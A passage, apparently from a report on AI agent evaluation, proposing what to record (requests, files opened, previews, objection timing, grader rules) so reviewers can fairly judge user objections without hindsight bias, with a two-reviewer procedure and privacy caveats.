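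Their examples also include graders that made mistakes of their own. One scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of a model's performance. If a grader marks down the folder because the user complained, a later reviewer needs to see whether the rules told the grader to do this. To judge post-result objections, an evaluation would also need to record what passed between the agent and the user:

| What to record | What it helps to decide |
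|---|---|
| The request in full, with the time and any earlier instructions | What the user asked for |
| The files and messages the agent could open, and which it did open | Whether it missed a sign of what she wanted |
| The agent's options and its estimated chance of an objection, saved before it acted | Whether the objection was predictable, without relying on hindsight |
| Any question or preview in its exact wording, whether she opened it and how she replied | Whether the procedure gave her a fair chance to object |
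| The result, what the agent told her about it and how long undoing it would take | Whether acting without asking was reasonable, and whether the message influenced her |
| The objection in her own words, when she made it and what she was looking at | Whether it concerns the result or something that happened afterwards |
| Her view some weeks later and on a similar task | Whether the objection lasts outside its original setting |
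| The grader's rules and verdict, and whether the grader knew her reaction | Whether outcome or hindsight bias could have affected the score |

The evaluation should record exactly when she objects. An objection made ten seconds after she opens the folder is probably about what she sees, while one made after a colleague complains may be about his reaction. The evaluation should also record whether she volunteered the objection or gave it in answer to "Is anything wrong?", since that question invites her to look for a problem.

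A log of everything the agent could open may contain private messages from people who never agreed to an evaluation. In many cases, the log could just list the available files and leave their contents where they are, as long as nobody changes them before the review. In a test with simulated users, the developers can keep everything.

Two reviewers could then divide the work. The first would see the record only up to the moment the agent acted, estimate the chance of an objection and judge the procedure. The second would see the whole record, including the complaint, and decide what to restore and what the agent should learn. If the second reviewer thinks the complaint was far more predictable than the first reviewer did, the developers should ask which fact in the earlier record supports that view.
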